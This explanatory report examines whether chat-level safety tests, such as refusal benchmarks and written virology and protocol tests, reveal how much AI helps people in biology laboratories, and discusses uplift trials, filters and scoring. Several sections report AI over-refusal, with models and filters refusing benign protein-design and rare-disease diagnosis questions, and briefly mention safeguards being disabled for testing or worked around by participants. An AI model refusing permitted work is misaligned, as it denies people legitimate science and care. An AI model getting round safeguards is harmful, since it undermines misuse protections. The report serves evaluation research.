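# Do Chat-Level Safety Tests Reveal How Much AI Helps in the Laboratory?

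## What uplift is and what a chat-level test can observe

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods, plan experiments and suggest why an experiment failed. Scientists use them for legitimate biology and chemistry, but the same help could be useful to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, so AI companies test their models for dangerous scientific ability before releasing them. Many of these are chat-level tests, in which testers examine only the model's text replies to written requests. Some check whether the model declines dangerous requests, and others check whether it answers science questions correctly.

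The companies' safety thresholds, however, concern what people could do. One threshold in Anthropic's September 2026 Claude Mythos 5.1 system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) is whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. The company draws on automated tests, trials with human participants and probing by outside experts, but it may leave out the trials for models that do not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. OpenAI also relies partly on tests that need no laboratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of OpenAI's newer tests: predicting whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, inventing computational methods, and running a simulated laboratory. The companies therefore base release decisions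 partly on inferring what people could do in a laboratory from what a model does on a screen.

### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who run uplift studies. The paper defines an uplift study as one that measures how much AI changes people's performance relative to a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI. The same person can't make a first attempt both with and without AI, so researchers usually assign participants to two groups at random. One group gets AI and the internet, and the other, the control group, gets only the internet.

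Readers need both the difference in success rates and the risk ratio to judge how much AI helps. Suppose 200 people attempt the same laboratory task, 100 with AI and 100 without it. If 30 succeed with AI and 20 without it, the difference is 10 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, is 30% / 20% = 1.5, where 1 would mean no difference. If only 3 people had succeeded with AI and 2 without it, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the AI would account for at most one extra success per 100 people, and chance could easily produce a gap that small.

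The size of a study also affects whether it can detect a difference. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true success rates were 20% and 30%, a trial with 100 people per group would find a statistically significant difference well under half of the time. A trial that finds "no significant difference" may therefore have been too small to detect a real one.

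Uplift also depends on which tools the control group can use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, points out that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants can open a commercial chatbot after hours. Either form of access to AI narrows the measured gap, even though the AI being tested is just as useful. Researchers can block AI tools for the control group, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did in their laboratory trial of 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. That gives a clean comparison with an internet that contains no AI, though fewer people now use such an internet. A company that wants to know what a new model adds to those already on the market would need to give the control group an older model.

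Not everyone uses the word this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute tied uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors, while OpenAI used the term for changes in performance between model versions. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic also reports "uplift" as a score from 0 to 4 that experts gave after working with the model. The biology experts' median was 2, which Anthropic's scale defines as saving an expert meaningful time. Such informed opinion is useful, but without a control group it is closer to a judgement of the model's answers than to a measurement of what people achieved. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer, since some studies find that AI does not improve people's performance at all.

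### Refusal, capability and uplift

Discussions of AI safety often conflate refusal, capability and uplift. Refusal is whether a system declines to answer, capability is whether its answer is right, and uplift is whether a person achieves more with the system than without it.

A system may refuse a request because the developer trained the model to decline it, or because the company runs a provider filter, a separate screen that can block a request or a reply regardless of how the model would respond. A refusal rate therefore measures how often the product refuses with its safeguards on, and is little evidence of what information the underlying model could provide without them.

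Testers often switch safeguards off to measure capability. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological filters disabled (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Anthropic took several of its Mythos 5.1 scores from an earlier version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Safety and capability tests can also use different amounts of computation. For an August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect the vast majority of usage, and its capability tests at maximum effort, to find an upper bound. Each choice suits its purpose, but a model's published refusal rate and capability score may come from different configurations, and a reader cannot combine them to work out what a member of the public would get from the product.

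Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through good questions, tools or settings. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Expert elicitation can overstate uplift, because an ordinary user may never ask the question that produces the best answer.

Much of what a capable model can do in biology is dual-use, meaning it can help with both legitimate research and causing harm. For example, OpenAI worked with industry experts to evaluate its life-science model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on medicinal chemistry and on help with laboratory protocols, and the same model met the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which grew out of a pilot study with volunteers, treats a capability as value-neutral until someone acts on it. This makes filters hard to design, because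 the designer can see the request but usually not the intention behind it. A strict filter will refuse some legitimate requests because they resemble dangerous ones, a problem called over-refusal.

### From request to laboratory result

Several steps separate a typed request from a finished experiment. The system replies or refuses. If it replies, the user has to understand the reply, judge whether to trust it, and carry out the work. The experiment then succeeds or fails. Different kinds of test stop at different points in this sequence.

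| Kind of test | Last thing the testers observe | What they do not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal test | Whether the system answers | Whether the answer is right or useful |
| Written benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) | Whether the answer is correct | What a user would make of it |
| Desk trial (people do written or computer-based science tasks with and without AI) | The plan or answer that a person produces | Whether the plan would work in a laboratory |
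| Bench trial (people do physical laboratory work with and without AI) | Whether the experiment succeeds | Whether other people, other tasks or newer models would give the same result |

The first two rows are chat-level tests. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools or equipment. Tests of agents fit the table less neatly because the agent does some of the steps a person would otherwise perform.

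The effect of a model's reply depends heavily on who reads it. A novice is a participant with little or no laboratory experience, but each study sets its own threshold. Hong and colleagues admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on practice in the relevant techniques, and half of them came from biological fields. An expert gains less from basic explanations but is better able to notice the model's errors. In its work with outside testers, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while those who didn't tended to carry them forward. In the pilot for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the AI invented details about the laboratory's equipment, and the volunteers became badly confused. A benchmark might count such an error as one wrong answer among many, but in the laboratory it can hold up the whole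 task.

Carrying out the work also takes tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or watching. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) describe a range of such knowledge, from manual techniques that a beginner can learn in days under supervision, or in weeks alone, to diagnosing failures that no manual describes, which takes years. They argue that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard, because many people can learn the basic skills. Their evidence is strongest on this narrow point about basic skills. The degree programmes and student competitions they cite show that large numbers of people learn routine skills, though mostly with teachers and equipment at hand.

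Incorrect advice can limit uplift, as can a lack of tacit knowledge. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of the 153-novice trial and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which caused some of the novices' trouble.

A better benchmark score need not mean much more success in the laboratory. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's reply is right 90% of the time, that a user given a right reply understands and follows it 60% of the time, that such a user then does the physical work properly half of the time, and that properly done work succeeds half of the time. The overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 13.5%. A model that was always right would raise it only to 15%. The benchmark would understate the model's value, however, if the model also helped users spot and fix their mistakes as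 they worked, because that would raise the later percentages too.

Two more invented cases show how widely refusal, capability and uplift can diverge. System A refuses 95% of the requests on a list of dangerous ones. A group of trainees uses it while learning to make a harmless protein, and nearly all their questions are ordinary, such as what an instrument reading means or why a sample went cloudy. System A answers these questions well, and 45 of 100 trainees succeed, compared with 30 of 100 using the internet alone, a risk ratio of 1.5. System B refuses nothing and scores 90% on a written biology test, but most of what it offers can be found online in a few minutes, and the trainees fail mainly because of clumsy handling that its advice does not fix. With System B, 31 of 100 succeed, a risk ratio of about 1.03.

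System A gave the trainees far more help than System B, even though System B looks more dangerous on a refusal test. Whether that help matters for security depends on how far skill at a harmless task carries over to a harmful one, and neither the refusal test nor the trial would show that.

### The case for measuring uplift directly

In the position paper *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2026) argue that developers should treat "harmful capability uplift" as a central safety measure. This is the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They object that safety benchmark scores tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. They also object that red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from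 a model, typically ends once the harmful text appears, and that testers rarely check what the same person could have done with a search engine.

The three conditions in their proposed experiment are people working alone with conventional tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-alone condition separates collaboration from cases in which the person merely passes on the model's answer. Their main measure, U, is performance with AI divided by performance without it, the same form as the risk ratio. If nobody in the control group can do the task at all but someone with AI can, U is infinite, and they would treat that result as grounds for the highest level of scrutiny.

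The flag makes sense in principle but is unreliable in a small study. If 5% of unaided people could do a task, a control group of ten would still contain no successes about 60% of the time, and a single success with AI would then produce an infinite ratio. Applying U to any kind of score, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, can also mislead. Suppose graders mark written plans out of 100 and a plan needs 80 to have any chance of working. If AI raises the average from 30 to 60, U is 2, even though there may be no more workable plans than before.

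Time is the biggest practical obstacle, because a large study with human participants can take months and models change faster than that. The MIT group proposes using existing trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, predicting each new model's uplift from its scores, and keeping human trials for spot checks and worrying predictions. Chat-level tests would then be legitimate predictors of uplift, provided that the relationship held for newer models. But estimating that relationship would take many comparable trials, and few exist. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. Vaccaro and colleagues also count work by OpenAI and Meta, but their table of public studies has only nine entries, four of them without a sample size. The ratios they could extract range from 0.94, slightly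 worse with AI, to 2.5.

Most of this evidence concerns biology. Six of the nine entries cover only biological tasks, and one covers cybersecurity. The other two combine chemical threats with biological ones or with a wider set, so none covers chemistry alone. Newer work also favors biology. In the chemical and biological part of the Mythos 5.1 system card, all of the automated tests are biological. For chemistry, Anthropic reports ratings from three experts. Two thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of 0.

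## What refusal tests measure

A refusal test measures how often an AI system declines requests from a fixed list. Between May and July 2026, three research groups published refusal tests for biology, the largest covering 52 models. The groups found refusal rates from almost zero to almost 100%. Part of that range reflects real differences between products, and the rest comes from the testers' choices about what to ask, how to access the model and what to count as a refusal.

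### How a refusal test works

Testers write a set of prompts and decide in advance which of them a system should refuse. They send each prompt several times because a model may refuse it once and answer it the next time. A judge then labels each reply. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for typical refusal phrases, or another language model. The refusal rate is the share of replies labeled as refusals. A rate of 50% could mean either that a model always refuses half of the prompts or that it refuses every prompt half of the time.

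*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 141 prompts about designing proteins on a computer, arranged in 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set describe the same task and differ only in the target protein. The benign version concerns a human protein with no known security risk. The borderline version concerns a protein from a serious pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The dual-use version concerns a toxin or a protein from an organism that US law tightly controls. If a model refuses one version and answers another, the reason should be the target rather than the task.

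The team sent each prompt to 19 models five times in May 2026 and collected 13,389 usable replies. A panel of other language models, usually three, acted as judges and labelled each reply as full help, partial help, indirect refusal (the model deflects or answers a narrower question), direct refusal, or no real response. The team used the majority label, and no judge assessed a model from its own company. In the main test, all three judges disagreed on only 2% of replies, nearly always about the type of refusal. The main refusal rate counts both direct and indirect refusals.

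### Refusing often and refusing well

On these identical prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Pooled across most of the models, the refusal rate rose with the risk of the target, from 20% for benign prompts to 34% for borderline ones and 42% for dual-use ones.

A high refusal rate may look like a sign of a safe model, but a model can reach one by refusing almost everything. Weidener and colleagues therefore also report Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. They define it as

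J = (refusal rate on dual-use prompts) − (refusal rate on benign prompts).

The first rate is the true positive rate and the second is the false positive rate. J is 1 if a model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign one, 0 if it refuses both equally often, and −1 if it does the reverse of the first case. The paper treats values above 0.6 as high discrimination and values below 0.2 as poor.

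A model that refuses more requests can be worse at telling dangerous ones from legitimate ones. In an invented example, two models each receive 100 dangerous requests and 100 legitimate ones. Model C refuses 90 of the dangerous requests and 70 of the legitimate ones, so it refuses 80% of all requests and its J is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Model D refuses 75 of the dangerous requests and 5 of the legitimate ones, so it refuses 40% of all requests, but its J is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70.

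The same thing happens with real models in RefusalBench:

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |

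xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J of all 19 models but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused the most and barely distinguished between the groups. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the tighter safeguards in Claude Opus 4.7 could not raise that rate. Opus 4.7 consistently refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them were benign.

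J also has limitations. It gives the two kinds of error equal weight, although Model D in the example above let 25 dangerous requests through and Model C only 10. It also doesn't account for how rare dangerous requests are. If 100 requests in a million were dangerous, Model C would stop 90 of them and wrongly refuse about 700,000 legitimate ones, while Model D would stop 75 and wrongly refuse about 50,000. Whether stopping 15 more dangerous requests justifies about 650,000 more wrong refusals depends on how much harm a single answer could do.

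J also depends on which prompts the testers think a model should refuse. The dual-use prompts in RefusalBench have a legitimate research purpose, and a vaccine researcher might reasonably count some refusals of them as mistakes. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 more prompts with an openly harmful aim and recalculated J with those in place of the dual-use prompts. J for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 0.132 to 0.922, because the model refused nearly all of the openly harmful prompts but usually gave at least some help with the dual-use ones. J for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 0.379 to 0.064. Three models, including Llama 3.3, each refused only one of 75 attempts at the openly harmful prompts, so their low refusal rates on the main test can't be a sign of careful judgement.

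### Partial help

A yes-or-no label hides partial help. Weidener and colleagues tested 18 models plus Llama 3.3, an older model included for comparison. Nine of the 18 refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial help with at least 10% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the extreme case, helping fully with 16% of the dual-use prompts and partially with 64%. A test with only two labels would have to count that 64% as either help, which would make the model look permissive, or refusal, which would make it look strict.

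The judges attached a safety-related reason, such as possible misuse, to about a third of the partial replies from these nine models. In those cases the model apparently detected the risk and helped anyway. According to the paper, a partial reply might contain nearly everything the user asked for with a warning attached, or only harmless background. The researchers have not yet graded the content, so the results from these nine models show a gap in what refusal tests record, but not how much practical help the tests miss.

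### Provider filters and the wording of a request

RefusalBench mostly could not separate a model's own refusals from blocks by a provider filter. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *BioSecBench-Refusal* by reading the full record of each run, where a filter leaves a recognisable error message. They tested agents on longer tasks, most with data files to analyse. Experts adapted 61 routine tasks from published research, and the other 46 were fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. The text of a concealed-hazard task looks ordinary, and the danger becomes clear only from analysing the accompanying biological data.

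The team tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model with software that lets it work as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed-hazard tasks. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Provider filters accounted for most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, for instance, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

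These results suggest that the wording of a request triggers refusal more than the underlying biology does. The routine tasks contain terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", which are common in legitimate papers. The experts who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided such terms. A system that assessed the biology would have refused the hazardous tasks more often, but most configurations refused the routine tasks more often. A filter that acts before the agent has examined the data has little information beyond the wording of the request.

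The two refusal rates also had a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 configurations, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the same surface features trigger both kinds of refusal. The correlation is weaker evidence than the reversal, because a strict company would tend to refuse more of everything, whatever its filter responds to, and that alone could produce a high correlation.

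The test was also built to separate wording from hazard. That is a good way to find out which of them a filter responds to, but it does not measure how often wording is a poor guide to hazard in ordinary use, where a dangerous request may well contain alarming words. In RefusalBench, whose prompts keep the task constant, the four Claude models refused 84% of the enzyme-design prompts about harmless human proteins, but only 10% of the prompts about predicting the structure of such proteins. The type of work therefore seems to matter as well as the name of the organism. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that keywords could still explain these results, because they did not test reworded versions of the same request.

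In a second version of the test, Wintermute and colleagues examined whether a model that could look at the data would do better than a filter. They asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed-hazard tasks, a small improvement on the 13% they rejected when told to do the work. The filters blocked so many runs that the models made few decisions of their own, and the researchers call the estimates preliminary.

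### Over-refusal in research

Both teams have a stake in the question. Weidener and colleagues work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, and researchers at American Wetware and LatchBio led BioSecBench-Refusal. All three firms build AI tools for biology, and refusals get in the way of their products, since one refusal can stop an automated process with many steps. In LatchBio's announcement of BioSecBench-Refusal, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes using frontier AI for bioengineering as a daily experience "of frustration". These interests may have influenced which requests the teams called benign or routine, though they don't make the measurements wrong. Wintermute and colleagues warn that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and that refusing one may reflect a stricter policy rather than an error.

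The third benchmark comes from SecureBio, whose main concern is misuse. (Its development costs were partly met by several AI companies, so it is not free of interests either.) Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sorted 542 expert-written prompts into three groups:

- 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, which they think models should refuse for everyone, apart from a few vetted specialists who test safeguards.
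- 149 prompts on dual-use research, which models should refuse for the general public but could answer for verified scientists.
- 144 prompts on harmless biology, which models should always answer. Some of these deliberately touch on sensitive subjects without asking for anything risky.

Each of 52 models received every prompt ten times. A block by the provider counted as a refusal. Otherwise, a jury of three language models judged whether the reply contained the requested content. A reply with warnings or gaps still counted as an answer, but one that gave only general background counted as a refusal.

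Models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the 398 high-risk prompts. Over-refusal was much rarer than in the other two benchmarks, and most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76.3%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (78.7%), Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Their unnecessary refusals clustered in topics of borderline risk. SecureBio's summary of the results, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, concludes that companies can make models safer without greatly increasing refusals of legitimate science.

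Differences in the prompts explain much of why over-refusal can be rare in one benchmark and common in another. BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be short and conceptual, while RefusalBench's benign prompts ask for a worked design method. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of the harmless prompts in BioTIER and 77% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench. A student with general questions and a protein engineer could therefore have quite different experiences of the same model.

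Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of the prompts in RefusalBench but fewer than 30% of even the high-risk prompts in BioTIER. Differences between the prompts may not fully explain this gap, and neither paper explains it. The two teams may have accessed the model through different services, and they handled empty replies differently, so I would not treat either figure as the model's general refusal rate.

Over-refusal can extend well beyond biosecurity. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the model, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on eight medical benchmarks. It refused 17% of the questions in MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, and 99% of the cases in RareBench, which tests the diagnosis of rare diseases from lists of symptoms. Many of the refused cases were inherited metabolic disorders in children.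 Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any text benchmark. Anthropic describes its biology filter as a guard against dual-use content, which these questions do not resemble. The researchers could not determine whether the filter caused the refusals.

### The same model by different routes

Refusal rates also depend on how people reach a model. Developers usually connect through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and the filters there may differ from those in a chat app. Anthropic's documentation describes a fallback for Claude Fable 5, in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the filter stops. Okonkwo and colleagues used the API and recorded 1,945 refusals. In each case, the API response still listed Fable 5 as the model, and the user got no answer. A product with the fallback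 switched on would presumably have answered many of the same questions.

Weidener and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anthropic's models in general. After adjusting for the task and the level of risk, they found that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 78, because it rests on only 18 models. The judges attributed 99.8% of the 2,223 refusals by Claude models to a safety policy. In a smaller follow-up with five models, changing the general instructions that precede a request moved the Claude models' refusal rates by at most 7 percentage points and the other models' rates by 27 to 87 points. The largest changes came from instructions to be cautious. The researchers therefore attribute the effect to Anthropic's whole access path,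 which includes the trained model and any filters around it.

Companies can also change a filter without releasing a new model. Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models in July, a few weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro now refused 73.5% of high-risk prompts, up from 45.5%, and nearly all of its refusals came from a filter, whereas none had in the first run. GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's had stayed the same. All four still answered the harmless prompts about as often as before. A published refusal rate therefore needs a date and a description of the route as well as a model name.

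Refusal rates depend on how the test is set up, even for an open-weight model, which stays the same after release. Marshall and colleagues found that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B refused 47.1% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives 61.3% for the same model on the same number of prompts. Reflection AI used a different three-member jury, which included GPT-OSS-120B, and three runs instead of ten. The 14-point gap is larger than many of the differences between models that a reader might want to interpret.

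The choice of test matters at least as much. Reflection AI reports that Beam, its open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, an average across many kinds of harm on the company's own test. But Beam refused only 64.6% of BioTIER's high-risk biology prompts.

### Counting refusals in a capability score

Refusals also distort tests of what a model can do. Suppose testers give a model the same task ten times. It refuses six times and succeeds in three of the other four runs. If the testers count refusals as failures, the score is 3/10, or 0.30. If they leave refusals out, it is 3/4, or 0.75. Both calculations are correct, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell which one the testers used.

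Counting refusals as wrong answers and leaving them out both have a reasonable purpose. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts them as wrong. This keeps the number of questions the same for every model and stops a model from raising its score by declining the hard ones. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) leaves out refused runs because it is meant to measure how well agents can do biological tasks when they attempt them. It marks any score for which the model refused at least half of the runs, including Claude Opus 4.6's perfect 1.00 on one DNA-design task. Refusals were rare, however, on its task with a laboratory robot.

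Counting refusals as wrong answers or leaving them out can reverse a comparison between models. Okonkwo and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 scored 79.7% on MedQA with refusals counted as wrong and 96.6% without them. It was the worst of the four models they tested by the first score and slightly ahead of the rest by the second. The other three models had all answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 did not get right, so difficulty was probably not the reason. On RareBench, leaving out refusals would mean judging the model on six answers out of 1,122 cases.

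How refusals are scored matters less when they are rare. On World-Class Biology, an advanced written test, Beam refused 4.9% of the time and scored 37.9% or 39.8%, depending on the scoring convention. That difference still moved it from eighth to sixth among 13 models.

Neither convention directly measures the underlying model's ability. Leaving refusals out assumes that the model would have done equally well on the runs it refused. In the ten-run example, it might have failed or succeeded on all six refused runs, so its score without any refusals could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.90. Counting refusals as failures better reflects what a user gets from the product by that route on that day. When the question is about dangerous capability, it is safer to test a version without the safeguards, as SecureBio and Anthropic did in the tests described earlier, or at least to publish the refusal rate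 with the score.

### Why refusal tests are still useful

Despite these problems, a refusal test checks a safeguard that real users meet, and a company can repeat it for every release and after every change to a filter. The full BioTIER test takes 5,420 replies per model and needs no volunteers or laboratory. Marshall and colleagues argue that uplift studies cannot replace tests that work at this scale, because of ethical limits, time and cost.

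Such tests can also locate a specific weakness. In BioTIER, the same topic accounted for 42% to 45% of the high-risk prompts that each of the four models with the most refusals wrongly answered. The researchers have withheld the topic's name, but a developer who learns it can fix the gap. A trial with human participants would be very unlikely to find such a narrow weakness.

Refusal rates are a much weaker guide to uplift. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers to their high-risk prompts were accurate or usable, and they describe the share of prompts answered as an upper limit on access to information, not as a measure of uplift. That limit applies only to these prompts, each sent once, in English, in a fresh conversation. Tests of single requests cannot measure help that accumulates over many requests. Participants in some desk trials have reported little difficulty despite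 the safeguards, which one would not expect from a high refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts.

A refusal rate also describes only one system, while a user can choose among many. In BioTIER, the most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts at least some of the time, and adding other models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio argues that strict safeguards on the best closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. In July, every open-weight model in its test refused fewer than half of the high-risk prompts. By November, Reflection AI had compared 13 open models, of which three refused at least half. The strictest, Muse Glimmer, refused 77.1%, and the ten models below half refused 35.9% or less.

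## Written tests of laboratory knowledge

Written benchmarks test whether a system's answers are right, while refusal tests check only whether it answers. Many biology benchmarks resemble exams, and a model can do well on textbook questions without being much help to someone whose experiment has failed. Some test designers have therefore tried to write questions that require laboratory experience. A question may describe a failed experiment and ask for the cause, include a photograph of cells, or present a protocol with an error to find. The designers usually give the same questions to working scientists and use their scores as the expert baseline.

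### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the most prominent benchmark of this kind. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio built it. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research experience (the average was nearly six years), and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

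The questions cover virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. Scientists use all the remaining techniques every day in legitimate research, so a high score indicates skill at troubleshooting, not knowledge about weapons.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that each VCT question comes with four to ten statements, and that a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Six statements allow 2⁶ = 64 possible selections, so a random guess would succeed less than 2% of the time. The format also makes scores understate knowledge. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right only 0.78⁶ ≈ 22% of the time. At 90% accuracy per statement, the figure would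 be 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%. A large gap in VCT scores can therefore come from a much smaller gap in accuracy on individual statements.

The 36 virologists who provided the baseline averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, even though they could use the internet. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median expert.

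These experts were competent in their own fields. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed was the right solution, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it had expected at identifying that consensus. It attributes the models' success to their having learned from the writing of a great many specialists, so that using one is like consulting a large group of colleagues. That would be valuable in a laboratory, where researchers often ask each other for advice. But models are scored on whether they agree with the consensus, and nobody runs the experiment to see whether the advice works.

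AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* drew a much stronger conclusion from the result, warning that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". However, the study compared models with experts and did not test what amateurs could do with a model.

### Scores in 2026

SecureBio has continued to run the VCT on new models, often before release:

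| Model | VCT score | Share of experts beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (tested April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (released June 2026) | about 54% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (released September 2026) | 57.8% | not given |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat every expert, and GPT-5.5 was the second. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded, and it scored almost as high (57.7%) on a second version of the test. But on World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of very rare specialist knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6%, below the 67.6% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

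GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% in OpenAI's own run of the VCT, or 63.11% after an adjustment that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The adjusted score is a cautious upper bound on what the model knows. The adjustment matters most on a 60-question multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge that OpenAI built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI's threshold is 80%, which is what experts score when their most common answer to each question is treated as their joint answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% before the adjustment and 90% after it. If refused questions scored zero in the lower figure, the model declined the equivalent of 16 questions and got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. It therefore passes if refusals count as right or are left out, but not if they count as wrong.

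### Finding the error in a protocol

LAB-Bench, a broad set of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse, includes a part called ProtocolQA. Its writers insert a serious error into a published protocol, describe the result of following the altered version, and ask how to fix it. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) doubt that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make. They also point out that anyone working from a published protocol could look up the correct version.

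By mid-2025 models scored so high on LAB-Bench that it had largely stopped distinguishing better models from worse ones. OpenAI made 108 of the ProtocolQA questions harder by removing the answer options. It gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 54%. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with refusals counted as correct. So although GPT-6 Astra has a record score on difficult virology questions, it is still worse than a good scientist at correcting common published methods in its own words.

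TroubleshootingBench, another of OpenAI's tests, avoids some of the weaknesses of ProtocolQA. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had personally used, and had to change several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, based on subtle or realistic mistakes. The 80th percentile score among 12 other experts was 36.4%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44% before any adjustment for refusals. The model passed the expert threshold on unpublished protocols but missed it on published ones. If it were mainly repeating protocols from its training data, one would expect the opposite. However, the two thresholds come from different small groups of experts, so the contrast may partly reflect who took each test.

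### Longer research tasks

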